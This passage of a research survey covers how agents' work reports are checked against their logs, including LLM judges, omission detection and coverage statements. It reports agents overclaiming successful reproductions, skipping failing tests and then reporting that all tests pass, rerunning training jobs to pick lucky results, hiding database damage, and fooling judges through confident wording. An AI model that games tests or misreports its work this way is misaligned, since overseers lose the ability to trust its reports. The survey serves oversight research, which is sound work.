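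The reproduction attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, mostly for computing time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker needs no model calls or new experiments, although it exceeded a limit of 20 to 40 minutes on some papers because their result files were so large. It therefore makes sense to trace every number and re-run only the results that matter most.

The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but a model auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

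Some of the failures were provenance errors. In 38 of the 400 attempts, the agent measured the wrong released item, such as the wrong trained model. In nine, it repeated a number from the authors' files instead of producing its own. A search for the target value would not have caught those nine.

The RECLAIM auditor traces every reported number to the command that produced it and can recompute results from saved outputs, but it does not rerun the experiment. Its judgements of success agreed fairly well with those of human graders. However, the agents could edit the folder that held the command log, and the researchers could not detect such changes, so the tracing is reliable only if the agent left the log intact.

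## Language models as judges of support

Rerunning an experiment or comparing two numbers can settle only some claims. When the billing agent reports that it "reviewed" six files or that the rounding bug is gone, someone has to decide what the claim means and whether the log contains enough evidence for it. Many checkers leave that decision to a language model. In published tests, one model judge missed more than half of the unsupported claims it read, while another system found over 80% of the faults that experts had marked. Much of the difference probably comes from what researchers gave the judge to read and asked it to decide.

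### What a judge reads and returns

A judge needs the claim, enough context to interpret it, and evidence. A system can show the judge the entries the agent cited, the entries a search found, or the whole log. Cited entries are short but can be one-sided. For "41 tests pass, none fail", the agent would cite E8 and leave out E7. The whole log avoids that problem, but it may contain hundreds of calls, and the judge may overlook the two that matter.

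The judge's instructions define support and list the permitted verdicts, which should include "unresolved". The judge should also return the identifier of each log entry it relied on and the words it found there. A program can then confirm that each entry exists and contains those words.

Researchers have tested judges on whether the log supports a claim, whether an answer matches the tool's output, and whether the agent completed the task. The answers to these questions can differ for the same run. For example, an agent that honestly reports a failure has made a supported claim about an unfinished task. A result on one question is therefore weak evidence about the others.

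### Claims in coding agents' reports

The most direct test of support comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used a model to classify the claims that their matching rules could not. They sampled 99 of these claims and, without seeing the model's verdicts, judged by hand whether any action in the session's log supported each one.

| | Human: supported | Human: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Model: supported | 29 | 37 |
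| Model: unsupported | 7 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%. They agreed on 56%, which gives a kappa of 0.185, only a little better than chance.

These counts also show how the model would perform as a checker. It flagged 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%) and 7 of the 36 supported ones (19%). Most of its flags were right, so a reader would have good reason to investigate them. But more than half of the claims it passed were unsupported, so a reader would have little reason to trust a claim because the model had passed it.

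The model would probably do better on a broader set, because the rules had already handled many of the claims that named a file or command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also stratified the sample by the model's verdict, so the percentages do not describe all the claims in their study.

Some of the disagreement may come from forcing a choice between two answers. In an earlier round that also allowed "partial", that was the answer in 77% of the judgements. Splitting merged claims before judging them would probably remove some of these cases.

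The rules and the model together classified 35.3% of all claims in the study as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat this figure as a lower bound because the model was lenient towards the agents, and they draw no conclusions from it.

### Answers that contradict or exceed a tool's output

Comparing one answer with the output of a few tool calls should be easier than searching a long log. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 48,741 such answers, with 11,606 kept for testing. Each answer is either correct or has one main fault: it contradicts the tool's output, adds something the output does not support, refers to an action no available tool can perform, or omits something the user asked for.

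A model or program created most of the faults by editing a correct answer or the tool's output, so the researchers knew what was wrong. Ten people then reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the category.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three models received only instructions. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, is much smaller, and the researchers trained it on the collection.

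| Kind of answer | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4-mini | Kimi 2.6 | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76 | 76 | 77 | 98 |
| Contradicts the output | 55 | 55 | 56 | 93 |
| Adds unsupported content | 69 | 68 | 71 | 96 |
| Refers to an impossible action | 59 | 59 | 60 | 95 |
| Leaves out needed information | 57 | 38 | 58 | 93 |

The prompted models did badly on contradictions, even though they are the most concrete of these faults and the easiest to catch with fixed rules. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered all three models' average scores.

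The trained model's impressive results may not carry over to natural errors. Its training and test examples came from the same editing process, and a model can learn the patterns that process leaves. Ivanov and colleagues found, for example, that the last sentence began "Would you like" in 99% of the answers that referred to an impossible action. They rewrote these endings and corrected a similar pattern in answer length, but other patterns could remain.

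The mix of faults also differs in practice. In the unedited faulty answers that the researchers collected from small models, the most common fault was omission, at 33%.

### From documents to logs

Many support checkers, such as the classifier in Gao and colleagues' citation tests, were trained on passages of text. *ToolHACE* measures how much of this skill transfers to tool output, because Ivanov and colleagues also trained models on other datasets and tested them on their own dataset.

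The best of the document collections was RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied source material, with the errors marked. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 72 on the first four rows of the table after training on RAGTruth, compared with 95 after training on tool output. The prompted models averaged about 65. Training on two other collections gave averages between 29 and 65, depending on the model.

Training on RAGTruth transferred worse to other parts of the task. At marking the exact words that were wrong, the model trained on RAGTruth scored 44, compared with 79 for the model trained on tool output and 66 to 68 for the prompted models. It scored only 13 on answers that left something out.

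A checker's accuracy on documents is likely to overstate its accuracy on tool output. A full log is even harder to check because later actions can make earlier evidence outdated. For example, a test result stops supporting "the tests pass" as soon as the agent edits the code again. A checker trained on documents, where the evidence stays the same, might not look for such changes.

### Whether the agent completed the task

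*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges on "false success", where an agent reports that a task is complete but the final state of the system shows otherwise. The main collection has 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents from eight model families handled requests about flights, shopping and phones. A program compared the final database with the expected one and found 1,730 failures.

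Text patterns then identified 616 of the failures as false successes, meaning that the closing message contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and did not admit failure. A person agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shopping tasks but only 3% in the phone tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false reports, but only one domain had such a check, so other differences between the domains could explain the gap.

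Five judges read a sample of conversations and returned a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level. Advani turned these into a score and used AUROC to measure how well the score separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a random false success ranks above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed, reached 0.64. A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

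Advani attributes the judges' failures to confident language. The judges gave much higher completion marks to conversations that ended in phrases like "successfully" than to those that ended in an apology or a handover. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed. Stronger evidence comes from a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success and left the tool calls unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, so confident wording alone can evidently mislead a judge, although most verdicts stayed the same.

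Some of the published comparisons exaggerate the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. At that proportion, even a perfect judge could have caught at most about 22% of them by flagging 10% of conversations. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

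A second test is even harder to interpret. Advani used 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps such as email and payments. In some runs the agent had recorded a success, and in the rest a failure. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54, and a classifier based on the sequence of calls reached 0.95. But the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A judge that rejected every run with equal confidence would have been correct each time and still scored 0.5. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, without their inputs or results, so they had little to check.

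The results are even weaker evidence of how well models judge support, which is different from task success. The insurance agent that granted a third payment arrangement failed its task, but a judge of support should still pass its report because the report is accurate. The judges in the study, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old by the standards of late 2026.

The classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shopping ones, or the reverse. Adding a hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back up to 0.83. The classifier also learns only what suspicious conversations tend to look like, so it cannot identify which sentence is false or which log entry contradicts it. It is best used to choose which reports a slower check should examine first.

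### What a judge loses when the log is shortened

A judge rarely sees everything that happened. Software may present several steps as one, show only what a subagent returned, or drop the early part of a long job. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how this affects judgments. They showed seven models the full records of runs from four existing benchmarks, then showed each model shortened records of the runs it had judged correctly.

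The models lost 31% of their correct verdicts when the software merged steps, 31% when it hid a subagent's work, and 20% when it removed earlier history. Lost verdicts were either wrong or missing. The loss rate depended heavily on how the judge worked.

| What the judge does | Steps merged | Subagent's work hidden | History removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict directly | 16% | 17% | 14% |
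| Can request missing records | 25% | 24% | 18% |
| Lists its evidence, then decides | 35% | 34% | 19% |
| Lists its evidence, decides, then audits the decision | 49% | 50% | 31% |

When the software merged steps, 15.8% of the direct judge's initially correct verdicts became wrong and 0.7% went missing. For the judge that listed its evidence first, 10.6% became wrong and 24% went missing. These figures weaken the first impression that the direct judge is the most reliable. Withholding a verdict is right when a shortened log no longer contains the evidence, and "unresolved" does far less harm in a work report than a wrong "supported". The comparison is inexact because each method began with a different set of correct verdicts.

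Giving the judges back the missing records recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models, the researchers compared this with simpler repairs. Asking again with the same shortened log recovered 23% to 33% of the losses, so some losses came from unstable verdicts rather than missing evidence. Restoring the names and order of the calls recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring the inputs and outputs as well recovered 74% to 83%. A checker that shows a judge only a list of tool names therefore leaves out much of the evidence the judge needs.

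These benchmarks test whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe, which of two runs was better and how agents behave under attack, but none tests a claim against a log. The judges also made many errors even when they had the full record. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 77% when it gave a direct verdict, depending on the benchmark.

### Judges that can open the files

A judge can also be an agent that searches the log, opens files and runs code. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of judge with one that reads the transcript in a single call, using runs of research agents. Experts had labelled 50 of the runs with the faults they contained, from a list of 45. The single-call judge was Claude Opus 5. The agent judge could open the research agent's code, logs, data and report, and had to cite specific evidence for every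 fault, such as a line number or an exact value.

| | Single call | Judge with the files |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Flags that were right | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Kappa with the experts | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The second judge agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another, which was a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of refining the list. It also had detailed rules and an automatic check that sent weak analyses back to be redone, so access to the files may explain only part of the gain. The researchers describe the 50 runs as a calibration sample, which suggests the judge may do somewhat worse on new runs.

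A judge that reads only the transcript or skims the code can miss a false claim. In one case, an agent had to search for the best setting for a quantum error-correction scheme. Its program contained a search function, but the search was switched off by default, so the program returned an answer stored in advance. A judge that saw the function could easily accept a claim that the program finds the best setting. To reject the claim, the judge would have to trace which part of the code ran.

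In another case, Claude Sonnet 5 was working on a question about trade. It found the published paper and described its method as a "replicable design", but then used a different measure and never applied that method. The run still received 1.0 on every part of its score because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the published one. If the agent had reported using the published method, a judge that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the false claim, while a judge of support would have checked the code for the method.

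The strongest result in favour of model judges comes from Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*. Their system looks for 14 kinds of misconduct in research agents' logs, including false reporting and the use of test data that the agent should not have touched. It uses two models:

1. The first model reads the log one segment at a time and keeps notes on the task's goals, its limits and the results of experiments.
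2. It picks out suspicious behaviour and places it in one or more of four groups: experiments, plans, claims and use of sources. Each group has a fixed set of questions, which the model answers using its notes and the relevant parts of the log.
3. It proposes violations and gives the lines of the log that show each one.
4. The second model checks each proposal against those lines and accepts it or sends it back.
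5. The second model then searches the whole log for violations that the first one missed.

Fixed code ensures the first model covers every segment and answers every question, and checks the line references and exact numbers. The notes are especially useful for checking claims, since a final report may state a result that the log recorded hundreds of steps earlier.

Seventeen AI researchers labelled the violations in 60 runs, which averaged nearly 800 steps. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations they labelled, and 87.1% of its findings matched a label. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was used to match the findings to the labels. The figures cover all 14 kinds of violation, so accuracy on reported claims alone could be higher or lower.

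Much of the system's success comes from the last step, in which the second model searches for missed violations. Before that search, the system had found 38.9% of all violations, and 93.2% of its findings were correct. As the search went on, detection more than doubled and precision fell by only six points. But when the researchers removed the first model in a test with a weaker second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, detection fell to 23%. Long logs seem to need both a systematic reading and a thorough search for missed violations.

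Siow and colleagues also ran RIDAR on 300 unlabelled runs, where it reported 3,964 violations, or about 13 per run. More than half concerned misreported work or inflated contributions. If its precision was the same as on the labelled runs, roughly 500 of these findings were false. In another test, the first model alone sent its findings to agents while they were still working. This reduced the violations left at the end from 14.9 to 9.4 per run, as counted by the full system.

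### Ways to improve the verdicts

Hiding the agent's prose is an obvious way to keep judges from trusting confident wording. Advani tried removing first the final message and then everything the agent had written. The table gives each judge's AUROC.

| Judge | Whole conversation | No final message | No agent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
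| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The gains are small and uneven, and with about 200 conversations in the comparison, differences of this size could be due to chance. A checker of reports must show the judge the claim, but it can hide the agent's running commentary. Doing so takes little effort and removes one known source of error, though it does not make a weak judge good.

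There is better evidence for judges that are asked narrower questions. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced one general judge with several that each looked for one kind of problem, such as a badly made tool call or a step that did not follow from earlier ones. On 59 runs by research agents, these judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked (95%), while a single general judge found at most 154 (55%). They also pointed to the right place in the log for 86% of the errors, compared with 49% for the general judge.

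Several judges have more chances to find each error, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. The 95% counts only the errors found, so the comparison favours the group in this respect. On the same benchmark, the narrow judges' assessments agreed with people's only 73% of the time on average.

Jia and colleagues split the question by type of problem. Splitting it by claim follows the same logic, but in earlier tests on public claims, this helped only when each claim had its own evidence. Judging claims separately can also hide a problem that shows up only when two claims are read together. In a study by Fei and colleagues, one agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was right, and a judge given the two error figures would accept the claim. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the finding "uninterpretable"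 in its own review. A judge would need that review, or the network's poor score, to see that the comparison was meaningless.

The case for using a different model family is mostly theoretical. Models tend to favour their own output, so a Claude judge may assess a Claude agent too leniently. RIDAR pairs a model from Z.ai with one from OpenAI for this reason, but Siow and colleagues do not compare the pair with two models from the same family. When they replaced the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Luna, detection fell by 29 points and precision rose by nine, so the choice of model within a family can also matter a great deal.

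The most promising remedy is to give the judge facts that software has already measured. In OverclaimBench, a script gave the judge the list of unopened files. Sheshanarayana and Goli found that restoring the original records helped much more than asking the judge to try again, which also supports this approach.

A model judge can still be wrong when it is given the evidence, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues found with their model verifier. Advani gave three judges the full specification of each task, including the actions expected of the agent. Adding the specification to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.53, but did not improve Llama's. Because the judges often failed to use the expected actions they were given, a program should make the comparison wherever it can and pass the judge the result instead of the raw material.

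## Finding what the report leaves out

A report can mislead even when the log supports every claim in it. In the billing example, "41 tests pass, none fail" matches E8, but the sentence gives a checker no reason to look at E7, where the agent switched off the two failing tests.

Auditors face the same problem with company accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for audits of US public companies, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded transactions took place) from completeness (the accounts include every transaction they should). An auditor can test occurrence by picking entries in the accounts and looking for the invoices behind them. That will never reveal an unrecorded debt, because there is no entry to pick. To find one, the auditor has to start from another source, such as suppliers' bills, and check that each bill appears in the accounts.

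Checking a report's claims against the log is a test of occurrence. A test of completeness has to start from the log.

### From the log to the report

The checker first lists the log entries that no claim refers to, then decides which of them the reader needed to know about. Suppose the billing agent's whole report is "I edited tax.py (E5). 41 tests pass, none fail (E8)."

| Entry | Does a claim refer to it? | Does the reader need it? |
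|---|---|---|
| E1–E4: list, read and search files | No | Only together, since they show that the agent opened two of the six files |
| E5: edit tax.py | Yes | Yes |
| E6: run the tests, 2 fail | No | Yes |
| E7: skip the two failing tests | No | Yes |
| E8: rerun the tests, 2 skipped | Yes | Yes, including the skipped tests |

Once the checker has matched claims to the log, it can easily list the entries the report doesn't mention. In this example there are six out of eight, and in a long session there could be hundreds. Most will be routine, so deciding which ones matter is the hard part.

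### How much of the log reports mention

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured the first step on real coding sessions, using the matches between claims and log entries that their rules and model had produced. They define omission as:

omission = 1 − (log entries matched by at least one claim ÷ all log entries)

Across 5,115 sessions, reports left out a mean of 90.6% and a median of 94.9% of what the agent had done.

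The formula makes a high score almost inevitable because each claim can match only one entry. With the typical four claims and 59 actions, the lowest possible score is 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. If three of the four claims matched an entry, the score would be 0.949, which is the observed median. A sentence such as "I edited twelve files" describes twelve actions, but the formula counts only one of them as reported.

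Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that reports must be shorter than logs, and they rejected one version of another measure because the difference in length would have capped it at about 0.13. They did not apply the same reasoning to their omission figure. They call that figure conservative because their lenient model could only add matches, which would lower it. But the one-match rule raises the figure, probably by more than the extra matches lower it.

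The measure also gives every action the same weight. The two-sentence billing report scores 0.75, and adding either "I skipped two failing tests (E7)" or "I listed the billing files (E1)" would lower the score to 0.625.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's second measure, recoverability, doesn't require matching claims to log entries. They had a model read only the report and list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the number of actions of each type with the number in the log. The mean F1 score was 0.20 and the median 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match.

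The length of the model's list also limits this score, and the researchers told the model not to pad the list with likely actions. If it listed four actions for a 59-action session and all four were right, the F1 would be 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. Five correct actions would give 0.16. The observed median falls between the two, so a typical score is about what a short, entirely accurate list would get.

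These results show that a reader can't reconstruct a session from the agent's report, but the missing actions may not have mattered. After adjusting for length, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high omission score is weak evidence that the work went wrong.

### Reports that follow the plan

What a report leaves out may depend on what the agent had intended to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

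repair = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log of what the agent did. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the plan when it had abandoned most of it.

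Some of this link may come from how the measures work. The agent's departure from its plan and part of the repair score both depend on how well a sequence fits the same log. A log with only one or two types of action would fit both the plan and the report badly, which would raise both scores. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but that does not account for the variety of actions.

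If the drift is real, reports are most likely to omit changes of plan. A checker could look for these by comparing the plan with the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest. The list of planned steps that the agent never took would be short, since the median plan had six steps and agents carried out most of them. The list of unplanned actions would be much less useful. On average, 87% of agents' actions appeared in no stated plan, partly because plans are much shorter than logs.

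### Testing what a reader can learn

Asking questions about the work is a better way to measure omission than counting actions, because one good sentence can answer several questions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this method on 37 software repairs. A model extracted facts, such as failures, decisions and risks, from the full record of each session and turned them into questions. Another model then answered the 4,799 questions, scoring 52.0% with the agent's accumulated reports, 73.6% with everything shown in the terminal, and 92.7% with the full record.

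In one session, the agent discovered that a change to Django, a web framework, could cause a server error for some users. If they changed their password and then used another device, they could see this error instead of being logged out. The agent's reports left out this condition.

Even on the 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, the gap was still 35 percentage points at the end of the session, although the agent had been asked in the last stage to assess the remaining risks.

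Many of the questions could still be about trivia, so Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models labeled relevant, the reader scored 55% with the reports and 91% with the full record. This gap is much stronger evidence of useful information missing from the reports than the omission score is, although no human supervisor decided what was useful.

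The results also show that a list of the entries no claim mentions can miss facts that a report mentions in too little detail. Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover. By their weighted estimates, reports mentioned 55% to 59% of such facts without enough detail and left out another 34% to 42% entirely. In the billing case, "I updated the test file (E7)" would take E7 off the list without telling the developer that two failing tests no longer run.

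Xu and colleagues tested this on 99 facts that reports had mentioned too vaguely. Adding another mention made no detectable difference to the reader's score, but adding evidence from the record raised it by 19 percentage points compared with the mention alone. A real system would probably gain less, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the evidence. Even so, a checker should look in the report for the specific fact a reader needs, such as the number of tests skipped, and not just a reference to the entry.

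When the researchers put the same kind of question to the agents, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. The information was available on request, but the developer in the billing case would have to suspect that the agent had disabled a test before asking about it, whereas software can send the question automatically every time.

### Entries that a report must disclose

The simplest approach is to decide which log entries matter before the job starts. *AS 1105* lets auditors select every item with a chosen characteristic, such as items that are unusual or especially prone to risk. A checker can do the same with a log and reject any report that doesn't account for the selected entries.

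| What the report must disclose | How software could find it | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failed command | An error, a failure count or a non-zero exit status | What failed and whether it still fails |
| A deletion | Files or records present before the job and missing afterwards | What has gone and whether a copy exists |
| A disabled test | An edit to a test file or a rise in the number skipped | Which tests, and their last result before the change |
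| A discarded run | An experiment whose result is missing from the report | How many runs there were and all their scores |

In the billing case, these rules would select E6, E7 and E8. A report containing only "41 tests pass, none fail" would be sent back.

Some of these disclosures would be short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of the actions they studied, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting shared code history.

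Failed commands are harder to handle because agents often make small mistakes and correct them. A failure should come off the list only if the same command later succeeds and the agent did not change the test in between. Without the second condition, the successful rerun at E8 would remove E6 from the list and hide the problem that the rule should reveal.

The disclosure should also include what the agent did to investigate a failed test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, agents usually dismissed the failure when one of their own tests failed. They first checked whether the test already failed on the code they had started with in only 23 of 321 cases. The billing agent also skipped this check.

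However, a failed test is not strong evidence of faulty code. In comparable groups of stages in *FeatureArc*, the code passed hidden tests 47.9% of the time when the agent's last test had failed and 52.9% when that test had passed. Readers need to know about the failure so they can decide whether to investigate, but a checker should not present it as proof that the work is wrong.

The best evidence on disclosure of damage comes from a test of database agents. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models jobs with hidden hazards. One job was to clear out test data without touching the live data stored nearby. Of 739 trials in which an agent caused damage, 123 ended without a report because the agent ran out of turns. The remaining 616 trials produced reports, at least 26 of which left out or denied the change.

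Most agents in this experiment therefore gave some account of the damage, and the largest problem was that some wrote no report. A rule that rejects incomplete reports cannot help in those cases, so the software should add the required disclosures itself, using the log and the state of the database, and let the agent explain them if it can.

Generating disclosures also avoids some of the difficulty of recognising them in prose. Kaya and colleagues used an automatic check to find reports that left out or denied a change. It flagged 49 reports, 23 of them wrongly. It also missed some misleading reports, so the 26 confirmed cases are a minimum.

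Fixed rules cover only the kinds of entry that someone anticipated. Under the auditing standard, auditors cannot project results from specially selected items to the rest, so a report that discloses every deletion may still leave out something else.

### Discarded runs

Repeating an experiment and reporting only the best result can make a report misleading even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a new training method makes no difference, and random variation between runs follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single run would show no gain on average, but the best of ten would show an average gain of about 1.5 points. A citation to that best run would still lead to a real result for the right method and metric.

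In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found agents doing this in InnovationEval, a test of whether AI can discover new machine-learning methods. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU hours to develop a training method that beat a strong existing one. It then compared their gains with those of a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

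When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training jobs. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset, so luck could raise the score on every one. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

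Without the gains from these reruns, Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved about 15% of the gain in the published paper, after adjusting for the extra time it took, and that gain seemed to come from existing techniques. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

Two agents on one task can't establish how common this is, but they show that tracing each number to its source is not enough to expose the selection, even though a complete log would contain the evidence. Software could group runs with the same method and settings, then require the report to give the number of runs, the average and the spread beside the best score. An agent could get around a rule that settings must match exactly by changing an unimportant one each time, so the software has to group near-duplicates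 too.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents that do AI research, describes a run whose records would reveal selective reporting. The agent tried to improve a model's score on an instruction-following test. It saved the code for each of 15 experiments with a note of what it had changed, why, and the resulting score. One early result of 0.52 looked better than the original model's 0.47, but it came from only 50 questions. On the full set of 541, every newly trained version did worse than the original.

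A reader who has the whole series can see why the 0.52 means little. The agent wrote this record itself, so it could have left experiments out. A list of every job launched, kept by the software that runs the jobs, would be better evidence that nothing is missing.

### Coverage that software calculates

Some omissions leave nothing in the log. An unread file has no entry, and neither does a row that a conversion program failed to create. A checker can detect these omissions only by comparing the work with a list of what it should have covered.

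The first-person account *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes how easy it is to miss this kind of omission. The writer had asked an agent to tidy a folder of personal notes. The agent copied bookmarks from the notes into a table of 723 rows, deleted 474 files and wrote a thorough report. The writer counted the deletions, opened four files that the agent had deliberately kept and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and everything matched.

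A separately written program later found 196 missing links. The original conversion had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The deleted files were still in version history, so the writer could recover the links and bring the table to 919 rows.

The rows the writer had checked came from notes with a single link, which the faulty program handled correctly. Reading those rows more carefully would not have helped, and a larger sample would not have included the missing links, because they had no rows. The writer concludes that the check has to start with the original notes and what each one should have produced.

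Reconciling the log with the report might also have missed the loss, because the log could show a single command that converted the notes, and the agent's report described that conversion. Only comparing the links in the notes with the rows in the table would reveal the loss.

A coverage statement puts the result of such a comparison in the report. Software calculates it, so the agent doesn't have to notice or admit the gap. For the billing job, it might read "Opened 2 of 6 files. Saw part of refund.py in a search. Did not open the other three." It would also help with OverclaimBench reports that omit such gaps. In one, GPT-5.6-terra described a security audit without mentioning that it hadn't opened 25 of the 100 files.

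The statement can miss omissions if it counts the wrong unit. In the bookmark case, "Converted 474 of 474 notes" could have been true while 196 links were missing. Counting links would have exposed the problem, but even a correct total can hide an error. The writer built a small exercise with five invented notes and a faulty table that had the right number of rows and links but one wrong address. A program caught the error by checking each link against the note it came from. It also caught a conversion that kept every link but dropped a useful instruction written beside one of them.

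These were deliberate errors in a tiny example, so they do not show how well such a program would work on real notes. They do show why the statement should name the missing items rather than give only a total. A person must also decide in advance which information is worth keeping, since no program can infer that from the number of links.

The list of expected items should not come from the process under test. When auditors use information produced by the company, the auditing standard requires them to test its completeness or the company's controls over its completeness. Claude Fable 5 took its list of experiments from its own launch script, so four missing experiments went unnoticed.

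Coverage also has to include work that belongs to no single agent. The bookmark account's writer had eight other agents each convert one of eight software projects on the same night. Each agent finished its project and reported success, but none updated the document that tracked all eight. Every report could have passed a check against its own log, but comparing the combined results with the overall job revealed the missing update.

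An agent can read every file it should and still miss problems in them. In that OverclaimBench audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four files containing the planted defects in full but reported only two of the defects. If it had said that it opened those files, that would have been true, but the reader would not have learned that it missed the other two defects.

### Leaving the choice to a model

Fixed rules and a list of items would both miss the Django problem, because the agent discovered it by reasoning and no command had to fail. A model can read the remaining entries and pick out those a reader would want to know about.

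The evidence that models do this well is limited. Xu and colleagues had two models label questions, and the models agreed on 87% of the 187 questions that both classified as relevant or irrelevant (kappa 0.64). That agreement is reasonable, but both models can be wrong in the same way about what matters to a person. Prompted models were also poor at spotting omissions in the ToolHACE tests, where they had much less to read than a full log.

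Xu and colleagues also had a model rewrite the agents' reports after seeing the full record, without making them longer. This raised readers' scores by about eight percentage points, which is useful but small compared with the gap of about 41 points between the reports and the full record. Rewrites that targeted particular information did no better than ordinary ones. More detail would help but make the reports longer.

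The model needs to receive related entries together, because "Edit the test file" looks routine until it is read after E6, where two tests in that file had failed. The model should also be able to add required disclosures but not remove any, so that a mistaken judgement about E7 could not cause it to be left out again.

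## What readers do with citations and warnings

A checker can put the two skipped tests at the top of the billing report, but this helps only if the developer reads the warning and acts on it. Experiments with chatbots and web agents suggest that people trust a text more when it has citations, although few follow them. Better displays of evidence have made checking faster but barely changed how many errors people catch.

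### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations, which software found by searching the web for the text of the finished answer. Some participants instead saw citations from other people's questions.

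Participants trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so they did not completely ignore the citations' content. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the direct comparison they describe covers only random citations that a participant had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

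Participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number, which displayed a web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%, and probably went on to read a cited page for fewer. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but this does not show that checking reduced their trust, because they may have chosen to check answers they already doubted.

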